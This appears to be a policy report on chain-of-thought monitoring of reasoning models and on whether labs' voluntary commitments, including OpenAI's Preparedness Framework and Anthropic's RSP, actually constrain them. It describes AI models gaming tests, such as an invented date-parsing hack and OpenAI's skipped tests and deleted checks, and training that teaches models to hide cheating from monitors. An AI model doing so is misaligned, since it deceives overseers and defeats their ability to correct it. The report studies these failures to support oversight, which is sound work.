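# Industry norms on keeping AI models monitorable, and whether voluntary commitments constrain frontier labs

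## How a model's reasoning is monitored and how that can be lost

Chain-of-thought monitoring means overseeing AI systems by reading the text they write while they work. It applies to reasoning models, a kind of large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2024 and that the leading developers now all build. An ordinary chat model begins its answer at once, but developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps, sometimes for many pages, before it answers or acts. That text is the chain of thought (CoT). In it, a model may try an approach, notice an error and start again, roughly as a person does on scrap paper.

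Monitoring the chain of thought matters for safety because a model's plan sometimes appears only there. Since 2025 the leading companies have said they want to keep this source of evidence. Most of their promises are voluntary, and keeping them can cost money or reduce speed or performance, so the promises may not change what the companies do.

An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose a company asks a model to repair a program that reads dates, and counts the job as done when forty automatic tests pass. The model's chain of thought runs:

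> Thirty-seven of the forty tests pass. The three failures all involve dates before 1900, and fixing them properly means rewriting the calendar code. I can read the test file, and it lists the expected answers. If I put those three answers in a table and call it a cache of common dates, all forty tests will pass.

It then submits this code:

```python
# Cache of common dates, for speed
COMMON_DATES = {
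    "29/02/1896": "1896-02-29",
    "31/12/1899": "1899-12-31",
    "01/03/1700": "1700-03-01",
}

def read_date(text):
    if text in COMMON_DATES:
        return COMMON_DATES[text]
    return general_reader(text)
```

The program passes all forty tests but still misreads other dates before 1900. A hurried reviewer would see the special handling of 1 March 1700 as a small, sensible speed-up, though a careful one might wonder why anyone would call it a common date. Anyone who read the model's reasoning would know at once that the date was handled separately to pass a test.

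A monitor is a person or, usually, another AI model that reads a model's reasoning to flag misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from inside and outside the leading companies, lists what the developer's system can do after a flag: block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review. Monitors miss some misbehaviour and also flag innocent work. The harm from a false alarm depends on the situation, and is small when the model can simply try again.

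### What a monitor can read, and who wants to read it

Besides the reasoning text, a monitor can read a model's actions, such as the code it writes, the commands it runs, the messages it sends and its final answers. It can also use the model's activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it computes each word. People can't interpret these numbers by reading them, so developers use probes, small classifiers that recognise patterns in them. OpenAI described a system in October 2026 that uses all three signals. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes screen the activations, and a reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. The company's frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also treats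 answer text, reasoning text and activations as separate layers of monitoring, because each can catch cases that the others miss.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives an exact measure of the value of reading activations as well as text. Let X be the prompt, T the written reasoning, A the activations that contribute to the output, and Y the property a monitor is meant to detect, such as cheating. A CoT monitor reads X and T, while an activation monitor also reads A. The performance gap between them depends on the conditional mutual information I(Y; A | X, T), which measures how much the activations reveal about Y beyond what the prompt and text already reveal. If the text contains everything relevant, this quantity is zero and the activations add nothing.

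The developer runs the model on its own machines and can record all of this. Evaluators who test a model before release, governments, and customers who let a model act on their data also want this information, but they usually see less of it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) arranges what an observer might see in four tiers: the internal computation, the raw reasoning, a processed version of that reasoning such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion. A summary, for example, may drop the hesitation and backtracking in the original and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models give customers only summaries, and that no vendor offers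 customers activation monitoring through its programming interface.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning, actions or internal activity. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls it two-sided because it depends on both the monitor and the model. A better monitor can detect more from the same text, and some models produce text that no available monitor can use. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that has the same intention but leaves it out.

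Faithfulness is the degree to which the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Li and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which a reasoning step is faithful only if the model's activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output.

A chain of thought can be easy to monitor even if it is not fully faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a post by OpenAI researchers, describes a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is not fully faithful because it omits a step the model used, but a monitor that also knows the fact can easily follow the work. A perfectly faithful chain of thought may also defeat a monitor that lacks the skill to judge it, just as a weak programmer may read an honest account of a subtle flaw and see nothing wrong.

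Guan and colleagues distinguish two reasons a monitor may not get the information it needs from a model's reasoning. The reasoning may leave the information out, which is a failure of faithfulness, as would have happened if the model in the date example had never mentioned its table of stolen answers. Or it may include the information in a form the monitor cannot understand, which is a failure of legibility, as would have happened if the model had described the table in a private shorthand.

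Guan and colleagues also say that OpenAI cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability, partly because faithfulness is hard or even impossible to measure. Monitorability also seems the better standard for judging companies' promises, because tests can at least approximate it.

### Reinforcement learning and graders

Most of the later disputes depend on a detail of how models are trained. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of human writing, so it strongly tends to use words as people do. Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer gives the model a task, and the model produces attempts at it, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. A grader, which may be a set of tests, an answer key or another AI model, gives each attempt a score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine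 its behaviour, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle repeats over a very large number of tasks.

The effect of training on a model's chain of thought depends heavily on what the grader sees. If the grader sees only the final answer, training still makes reasoning that tends to lead to good answers more common, but it doesn't reward or penalize the reasoning for how honest it sounds. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought in this respect to activations, which training also shapes only through their effect on the result. The chain of thought may therefore contain things that the model's public answers, which developers do train to look good, would leave out.

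Graders also have flaws, and reward hacking means exploiting them to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The table of dates is a reward hack. It gets full marks, so training on it would make similar cheating more likely. A developer who notices may respond by showing the grader the reasoning as well and deducting points for mentions of cheating. But the model can avoid the deduction either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and a grader that misses the cheat in the code cannot distinguish between the two.

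The same AI model, with the same instructions, can be either a monitor or a grader. It is a monitor when its verdict goes to a person or a blocking system, and a grader when its verdict feeds into the training reward.

### How monitorability falls

The most direct way for a developer to lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning is to reward or penalise the model for what its chain of thought says. OpenAI researchers showed by experiment in 2025 that this optimisation pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. A developer may apply it only to make the reasoning shorter, better organised or free of offensive language. Korbak and colleagues also describe indirect forms of the pressure. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good may change the reasoning too. Human raters who see the reasoning may let it affect their scores. Even a developer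 who uses a monitor only to find and fix faulty training tasks may, over several training runs, select for models whose hacks the monitor misses.

One argument for training the reasoning directly, which researchers call process supervision, is that it might make models reason more safely. Korbak and colleagues concede that an unconditional rule against it could exclude useful safety methods, and they leave open whether such a rule is justified.

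Reasoning can also drift out of readable language when training rewards only the result, because the reward then does not favour good English over abbreviated jargon that works equally well for the model. Habits learned from human writing limit this drift, but using much more computing power for reinforcement learning may weaken them. OpenAI adds that random noise in training could have a similar effect.

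Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which process each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack. If a line of thought needs more steps than the stack has room for, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back in at the bottom, using the text as working memory. A model's opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computing steps it can take without passing through readable text. In a standard transformer, the number of layers limits this depth.

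Other designs remove that limit. In latent reasoning, a model carries out its intermediate steps in internal numerical states instead of writing them down. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes this as trading a readable chain of reasoning for efficiency. A related design, recurrent depth, passes internal states through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines this design.

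A model of conventional design can also become less dependent on text. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to think aloud from tasks on which it merely tends to. Monitoring is more secure when the model needs to, because it cannot do the task without writing its reasoning, though it may still leave out the incriminating part. As a model's no-CoT capability (what it can do without writing any reasoning) grows, fewer tasks require text. OpenAI gives a reason to expect this growth: larger models do more computation for each piece of text, so more of the work can happen in activations. When a model only tends to think aloud, monitoring depends largely on CoT controllability, which is how often the model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when instructed to. High controllability shows that a model could write its reasoning differently, but it does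 not show that the model is hiding anything.

Finally, a developer can withhold the reasoning text. The developer can then monitor the model as well as before, but everyone else is much less able to. Two aims of the safety movement, transparency and preserving candid reasoning, conflict here. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, declines to recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, because publication would tempt them to train models to make it presentable. That is a good argument against publishing the text, but a much weaker one against giving evaluators confidential access, since they have no reason to object to unpolished reasoning.

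### Four kinds of commitment

Companies make four kinds of promises about monitorability, including commitments on training and on architecture. Training commitments cover what may influence the reward. For example, OpenAI issued a guideline in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Architecture commitments cover which designs a company will build or release. The Frontier Model Forum's version asks developers to prefer designs that need text for long reasoning, "all else equal", until other methods of inspection give similar insight.

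A company that makes a reporting commitment agrees to measure monitorability and publish the results, normally in a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a new model. Guan and colleagues promise this for OpenAI's future frontier reasoning models, for as long as CoT monitorability remains an important layer of the company's safety strategy. Access commitments determine which outsiders may see a model's reasoning, activations or training records. The most far-reaching of these allow an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside the company with access to internal models and records.

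Many of these promises appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies state which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses 65 weighted criteria to assess what twelve of them commit each company to do. That depends partly on the wording. A company that "aims" to avoid "strong" pressure on the reasoning still has a good deal of freedom to apply pressure. It also depends on the company's conduct, which can be judged by three tests.

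The most important test of a voluntary commitment is whether the company gave up something it would otherwise have done. A promise to avoid a design that nobody in the company wanted to build does not constrain it. Better evidence would be a cancelled training run, a delayed release or a monitorability tax, meaning performance or money that a developer sacrifices to keep a model monitorable. OpenAI's example of such a tax is running a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly, which uses more computing power for about the same ability. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). By the company's account,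 the pause was a real sacrifice, but it is evidence that a particular promise constrained OpenAI only if the company would have carried on without that promise. That is harder to establish than the sacrifice itself.

The four kinds of commitment also differ greatly in who can detect a breach. Anyone can read a system card and see that a promised result is missing, and an evaluator knows immediately if a company refuses it access. But only the company's own records show what a grader saw during training, and outsiders may know little about the architecture of an unreleased model. The absence of known breaches in training or architecture is therefore weak evidence of compliance unless someone independent has checked.

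The remaining test is whether the company suffered any consequences from the breach, such as retraining a model, a postponed launch, a fine or lost customers. Embarrassment also counts, though it is a minor consequence. This test needs care because a company that finds and discloses its own breach has done what outsiders should want, and a heavy penalty for disclosure would discourage other companies from looking for their own breaches.

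## How the norm was first stated, 2025 to January 2026

Within eleven months, one company, a large group of researchers and an industry body each published advice on keeping models' reasoning useful to monitors. The advice began with an experiment at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's experiment, March 2025

Bowen Baker and five colleagues described the experiment in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). They were training a reasoning model of the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini on programming tasks. In each task, the model received a partly written code repository and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass, which are small programs that each check one part of the code. The model alternated between reasoning and actions such as opening or editing a file.

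The model often cheated, and it often said so openly in its reasoning. In one case it reasoned that a certain function, placed in a configuration file, would skip every test. It then wrote the function and passed without building anything. In other cases its reasoning contained the words "Let's hack". Twice during the run, the model found an exploit that worked in nearly every training environment, and the rate of cheating rose sharply until staff fixed the bugs behind it.

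The researchers used GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, as the monitor and gave it a simple prompt. They compared a version that read only the monitored model's actions with one that also read its reasoning. The version that read the reasoning caught far more hacks and missed almost none that the action-only version caught. OpenAI expected the gap to widen as models take on bigger jobs, since a bug planted somewhere in 10,000 lines of new code is very hard to find from the code alone. The comparison covers only hacks that at least one of the monitors flagged, so it doesn't measure how much cheating escaped both.

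The researchers then used the monitor as a grader. They trained one model with the usual reward and another with a reward that dropped whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The penalised model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often, but the monitor caught almost none of its remaining cheating. In one sample, the model deleted the check from the test file after reasoning that reads like a rambling diagnosis of why a counter goes up when it shouldn't. The closest that reasoning comes to a confession is a closing remark that the test might be "adapted to behavior".

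A monitor that read the edit would probably have caught that hack. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of hack was possible only because the monitor in the penalty experiment saw the model's reasoning but not its actions. The researchers designed it that way to isolate the effect of penalising reasoning. A grader that also reads the code would leave less room for crude cheats, but cheats too subtle to spot in the code would still be a problem, and developers most want to see the reasoning in those cases.

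### Why the penalty teaches concealment

A calculation with invented numbers explains both halves of OpenAI's result. Suppose that cheating always passes the tests and earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt succeeds, and earns the same reward, with probability p. The monitor flags the reasoning behind a cheat with probability q, and each flag reduces the reward by c. If we ignore false alarms, the average reward is p for honest work and 1 − cq for cheating, so honest work has the higher average reward only when p is greater than 1 − cq.

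At the start the model cheats openly, so q is close to 1. With c also set to 1, cheating earns almost no reward, and honest work earns more on any task the model can sometimes solve. Training therefore pushes the model towards honest solutions, which is the improvement OpenAI saw.

But in some cheating attempts, the model's reasoning happens to mention the plan only vaguely or not at all. Those attempts get past the monitor and receive the full reward, so training makes reasoning like theirs more common, and q falls. At q = 0.2, cheating earns 0.8, and honest work earns more only on tasks that the model solves more than 80% of the time. At q = 0, honest work never earns more. The model keeps cheating on the hard tasks, where honest attempts usually fail, and its reasoning no longer mentions the cheating.

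Training can cause this just by favouring attempts that happen to be less explicit, even if the model doesn't want to deceive anyone. Dropping a sentence from the reasoning is usually a much smaller change than learning to solve a hard problem. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* later described models' limited ability to change their reasoning on request, which the company finds reassuring. But a model that cannot do this could still stop admitting misbehaviour in its reasoning after training of this kind.

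The calculation also shows that a falling flag rate can be misleading. The flag rate is the rate of cheating multiplied by q, so a fall from 50% of attempts to 1% may mean that the model has almost stopped cheating, or that it cheats as often as before but q is now 0.02.

OpenAI's researchers therefore advised developers not to apply "strong optimization pressure" directly to the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models. They reported that light pressure can produce more capable and better-behaved models, but urged "extreme caution" even then, because it is hard to measure when a model begins to hide its intent. Since unrestricted reasoning may contain material a company doesn't want customers to see, they suggested that a separate model could summarise or clean up the text for customers, leaving the original unchanged.

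OpenAI hoped researchers would find ways to train reasoning directly without this drawback, and recommended restraint until they did. It did not define "strong", so a company that applied some pressure could reasonably claim to have followed the advice.

### The joint paper, July 2025

Four months later, the position paper by Korbak and colleagues spread the idea across the industry. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and independent testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it, and five of the six people who wrote OpenAI's March publication also signed it. According to a note on the first page, the views are those of the individual authors and not necessarily of their institutions, so the paper did not commit any company to anything.

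The paper makes three requests of frontier developers, each worded with "should". Developers should work towards standard evaluations of monitorability. Once credible evaluations exist, developers should run them periodically and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, unless the evaluations demonstrably lack safety value for the models in question. Developers should also use monitorability scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

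Under the last request, which sounds the most demanding, developers need only "consider" the scores alongside other evidence. The examples are even weaker. If a new architecture would lack a monitorable chain of thought, developers "might consider" whether to go ahead, and then document the decision in the system card if they release the model. If monitorability falls during training, they "might prefer" an earlier version of the model. If training the reasoning directly made a model much better aligned but slightly less monitorable, they "might decide" that the loss was acceptable. A company could therefore go ahead with the architecture, keep the later version of the model and train the reasoning directly, and still comply in full as long as it had considered each choice.

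Korbak and colleagues ask researchers to find out which kinds and amounts of direct and indirect pressure a model can undergo without becoming much harder to monitor, but they don't ask developers to follow OpenAI's advice against strong pressure on the reasoning. They also leave open what level of monitorability would be enough to rely on, and decline to take a position on whether companies should show the reasoning to users.

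This was a fair summary of the evidence at the time, and it would have been odd for scientists to demand a fixed rule that they thought might block useful safety methods. But as a commitment, the paper contains little that anyone could breach. The closest is its request to publish results, which applies only once "credible" evaluations exist, and nobody is assigned to decide when they do.

### The Frontier Model Forum's brief, January 2026

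The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), dated 27 January, carries more institutional weight, because an association of developers published it. It recommends four "industry norms":

1. **Develop and publish monitorability evaluations.** Once standard evaluations exist, developers should run them and report the results in model cards (another name for system cards) "as appropriate".
2. **Prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".** This holds "all else equal". Developers should, "where appropriate", avoid training the reasoning for purposes other than producing better outputs and actions.
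3. **Prefer architectures that need the chain of thought for long serial reasoning.** This also holds "all else equal", and only until interpretability methods, which read a model's internal states, give similar insight. Until then developers should count the harm to monitoring as a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning.
4. **Treat monitorability as a key safety feature.** Developers should let monitorability scores guide their choices of algorithms, data and architecture.

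The Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. For example, it says future research may show that process supervision is the right approach even if it makes models harder to monitor.

The Forum illustrates the fourth norm with an easy case: developers "might" reject a change that would slightly improve a model's abilities but make its reasoning much harder to read. The Forum gives no guidance on a change that would greatly improve a model but make its reasoning somewhat harder to read, which is where commercial pressure would be strongest.

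The second norm's exception for "better outputs and actions" also leaves a gap. OpenAI penalised reasoning about cheating in order to reduce cheating, and the penalised model did cheat less. Less cheating is a better action, so the exception, read literally, would allow what OpenAI had warned against ten months earlier. The Forum presumably meant that the chain of thought should change only through its effect on results, with no reward based on the text itself, but it did not write that clearer rule.

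| | OpenAI, March 2025 | Korbak and colleagues, July 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the statement | Six researchers, on the company's website | Individual researchers, not their employers | An association of developers |
| Training the reasoning | "Strongly recommend" against strong direct supervision | A question for research | Prefer not to make it "look nice", all else equal |
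| Architecture | Nothing | Developers "might consider" whether to proceed | Prefer designs that need text, all else equal |
| Publishing results | Nothing | Developers should, once credible evaluations exist | Developers should, once standard evaluations exist, as appropriate |
| Consequence of ignoring it | None | None | None |

Of the three statements, OpenAI's advice in March 2025 was the narrowest and the firmest. By January 2026 the norm covered architecture and reporting as well as training, and an industry body backed it, but almost every part of it was qualified. The Forum went further than OpenAI in one respect, by covering any training meant to make reasoning look nice, however light. None of the three statements binds a named company or assigns anyone to judge compliance. Any firmer language is in the companies' own safety frameworks.

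### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

The training rule that people took from these documents, in its simplest form, is that a developer should not reward or penalise a model for the content of its chain of thought. The rule is meant to keep the reasoning informative enough for a monitor to catch misbehaviour. A developer can follow the rule and still make the reasoning too uninformative for that, and it is also possible to keep the reasoning informative enough while breaking the rule.

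*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first published in January 2025, before any of the three statements, describes an early case. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. A chain of thought of 1,000 words with 200 in the wrong language would score 0.8. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward and accepted a slight drop in the model's performance to make the reasoning more readable.

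DeepSeek's reward breaks the letter of the rule, and it fits the Forum's phrase about looking nice fairly well, since DeepSeek justified it by human preference. But it does little to undermine the rule's purpose. A plan to cheat scores the same as an honest plan if both are in good English, so the reward gives the model no incentive to hide its intentions. It also makes the text easier to follow for people who read only one of the languages, though it is less help to an AI monitor that reads both. However, the drop in performance might suggest that switching languages helped the model think. If it did, some of that thinking may now happen without appearing in the text.

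DeepSeek's harmlessness reward is harder to defend, because it breaks the rule as written and could undermine its purpose. Late in training, DeepSeek used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness model, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored the reasoning as well. Such a reward can penalise a model for writing down an unsafe thought even when its answer is fine. The same incentive taught OpenAI's model to conceal its intent.

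### Rewards that never touch the reasoning

A developer can also follow the rule exactly and still end up with reasoning that is of little use to a monitor. This can happen when training on answers also changes the reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that supervising only a model's outputs can produce obfuscated reasoning that carries over to unseen tasks.

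A model's reasoning may also not change to reflect what the model has learned to do. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this with pairs of models. For each of three tasks, they trained one model on a reward that matched the instructions and another on a flawed reward that favoured something else. In the first task, the instructions set a word limit, and the flawed reward favoured exceeding it. In the second, the model scored pairs of answers that people had rated equally good, and the flawed reward was higher when it preferred Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the model wrote code, and it received the flawed reward only for code that passed some of the tests and failed others. None of the rewards depended on the reasoning.

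The models trained on flawed rewards hacked in 87% of cases, compared with 5% for the others, averaged over the tasks and three open-weight models. A monitor given the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the word-limit task, some answers were three times the limit even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Yan and Hewitt explain that the models keep reasoning about the prompt's instructions while learning to produce outputs that earn reward.

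Two features of the design make the result look worse than it might be in practice. The monitor didn't see the answers, and a word count would have caught the overlong ones. The word-limit and Gemini hacks also need hardly any planning, so the models didn't need to work them out in text, whereas the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour probably do require long reasoning. Still, the finding changes how the 2025 evidence from OpenAI looks. OpenAI's model had also learned from flawed rewards without any penalty on its reasoning, and its reasoning described the hacks openly. That openness now looks specific to particular models and tasks, rather than something a developer gets automatically by not penalising the reasoning.

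*Monitorability as a Free Gift* supports this reading. Earlier researchers had reported that monitorability can rise by itself early in reinforcement learning, which would ease the 2025 worry that reasoning drifts out of readable language. The new evaluation covered several model families and kinds of training data, and found that the improvement is not universal. It depends strongly on the data, especially on their diversity and whether they include instruction-following examples.

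Yan and Hewitt's remedy also leaves the reward unchanged. They collect a model's attempts throughout training, along with their rewards, and ask a language model to guess what the reward favours. They keep the guess that most helps an untrained model score well, and add it to the prompt during further training. The model then tends to reason openly about the flaw. On the coding task, one model wrote that it needed "to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. A developer could use this method without breaking the rule as worded, even though the method aims to change what the reasoning says.

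### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues go further and reward the reasoning itself, based on the idea that a chain of thought helps a monitor when it reveals something about the output that the prompt doesn't. For each prompt, the model produces a group of attempts, each with its own reasoning and output. The training program calculates how likely each output is given its own reasoning, and how likely it is on average across all the reasoning in the group. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, divided by the length of the output.

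Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has probability 0.8 given its own reasoning but 0.2 given each of the other three. The average probability is 0.35, the ratio of 0.8 to that average is about 2.3, and the reward before dividing by length is about 0.83. If the reasoning were so vague that the output was equally likely under all four, the ratio would be 1 and the reward zero. In the date-reading example, reasoning that mentions a table of stolen answers would get a higher reward than general remarks about calendars, because it makes the cheating code far more likely.

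A model might raise this score by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how much the model can change the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning. They also focus the training on the least informative attempts. The training doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to evade one.

They tried the method on models that researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor. One was a small coding model trained to evade a monitor, as in OpenAI's experiment. Before the treatment, it cheated in 86.3% of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. Afterwards, it cheated in 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of them. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, a large improvement, though the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. The treatment changed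 the model's behavior as well as how openly it reasoned, and the model wrote correct code far more often. Without the limit on changing outputs, the monitor caught more cheats (54.5%) but also flagged 20.1% of honest work, compared with 3.9% when the limit was in place.

Another model had learned concealment without any reward on its reasoning. Researchers had trained it on documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers and described a monitor that would get it shut down if its reasoning revealed this. It denied the defects in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After the treatment, it denied them in 24.5% of those conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

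The method breaks the rule as written, because it directly rewards the wording of the reasoning. It also falls outside the Forum's exception, since it aims for more informative reasoning rather than better outputs. But it serves the rule's purpose and is the kind of research OpenAI hoped for in 2025. Anwar and colleagues present it as a supplement to the current practice of shielding reasoning from direct pressure, not a replacement for it. The February 2026 paper *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* had already used a similar reward to keep reasoning honest while a model trained against a monitor. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that three other training methods generally made reasoning easier to monitor.

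A company would be unwise to treat this as permission to train the reasoning of its largest models. The damage to the models was deliberate, and Anwar and colleagues say the gains have not yet been shown to extend to failures that arise on their own in stronger systems. They have not yet tested whether the gains survive later training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor. They also concede that no training objective can rule out a model learning to write reasoning that looks open while keeping the ability to conceal.

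### Rules about methods and rules about results

These cases suggest judging a model by how well a monitor can catch it, however it was trained. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion, opens with such a proposal ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a model's internal states). Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it failed to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after testers had tried hard to bring out its abilities. The rule would allow training like Anwar and colleagues' if that training worked. It would also stop a company from relying on a model that had become opaque because only its answers were rewarded, if that made the model good at hiding sabotage.

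One respondent in the same discussion objects to the timing. A company would run the test after paying for the training, when many of its staff wanted to release the model, so every dispute over the result would lean towards release. Because retraining is extremely expensive, the company would be tempted by a cheap partial fix. The tests would also cover only the kinds of sabotage that testers had thought of. The respondent favours adding a rule on architecture, which companies could settle before paying for training. The proposal's author answers that it is easier to get a new design withdrawn once there is evidence that it harms monitoring. The other side replies that the harm might build up over several generations of models, by which time the company could be too committed to the design to give it up.

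The objection about timing seems right, and it is a reason to keep a simple rule on training as well. A company can check before a run whether its graders will be given the reasoning, without having to interpret a test. The rule will sometimes forbid useful training and will miss the failures that Yan and Hewitt found, so companies also need to test the finished model. The rule also works only if the company knows what its graders are given, and both Anthropic and OpenAI later found that they had accidentally given the reasoning to some of theirs.

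## What company safety frameworks promise

Companies would normally put a firm promise about monitorability in their safety frameworks, but the published frameworks contain very little about it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Most frameworks require certain safeguards once a model crosses a threshold for a dangerous ability. A framework could include monitorability as a threshold, which a model would cross once nobody could follow its reasoning, or as a safeguard that the company has to keep.

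### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

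The framework's 21 pages contain no mention of chains of thought. The closest OpenAI comes is one line in an appendix on misaligned models, meaning models that might cause harm of their own accord. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against this before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI can meet the requirement by showing that "one or more" of five claims covers each plausible route to harm:

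- The model cannot act autonomously.
- It reliably applies human values.
- It reliably follows instructions.
- People and AI monitors oversee it effectively.
- The surrounding system leaves it no way to do damage.

OpenAI suggests four safeguards to support the claim about oversight: human review of the model's reasoning in a faithful and interpretable form, an AI monitor, human approval of the model's actions, and a log that nobody can edit. OpenAI says these are examples, not a checklist. A model with unreadable reasoning could therefore satisfy the framework if OpenAI judged that the model's sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs, was strong enough.

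The same appendix describes a good test of monitorability that OpenAI could choose to use. Testers would train a model to be as adversarial as possible, or act as one themselves, and check that the monitors still caught nearly all the harmful behaviour. OpenAI also lists "Undermining Safeguards", which includes deceiving or colluding with monitors, as an ability to research. If a High or Critical model had this ability, OpenAI's argument for the model's safety would have to hold up despite it. But OpenAI calls this requirement a "potential" response and sets no threshold for the ability.

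*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, calls the standard for High capability "super vague" and objects that readers cannot tell how much assurance would be enough. This objection is plainly right about monitorability, since a company cannot fall short of a level it never stated.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so OpenAI can amend it without anyone else's consent.

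In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching those thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then OpenAI had determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. In May 2026 it had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

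### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Since version 3.0 took effect in February, the policy has had three main parts: recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets goals for Anthropic, and Risk Reports that assess the dangers of Anthropic's models. None of the policy's headings concerns chains of thought or monitorability.

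The Roadmap covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress. A goal on readable reasoning would fit in the Roadmap, but Anthropic could replace it, as it has replaced other goals. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that it had launched ambitious research projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for running them.

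Risk Reports matter more for monitorability, because Anthropic's argument that a model is safe may depend on being able to read the model's reasoning. The policy has sections on what the reports contain, what Anthropic may redact and how outsiders review them. These general reporting and access commitments are relevant to monitorability only when Anthropic's safety argument relies on it.

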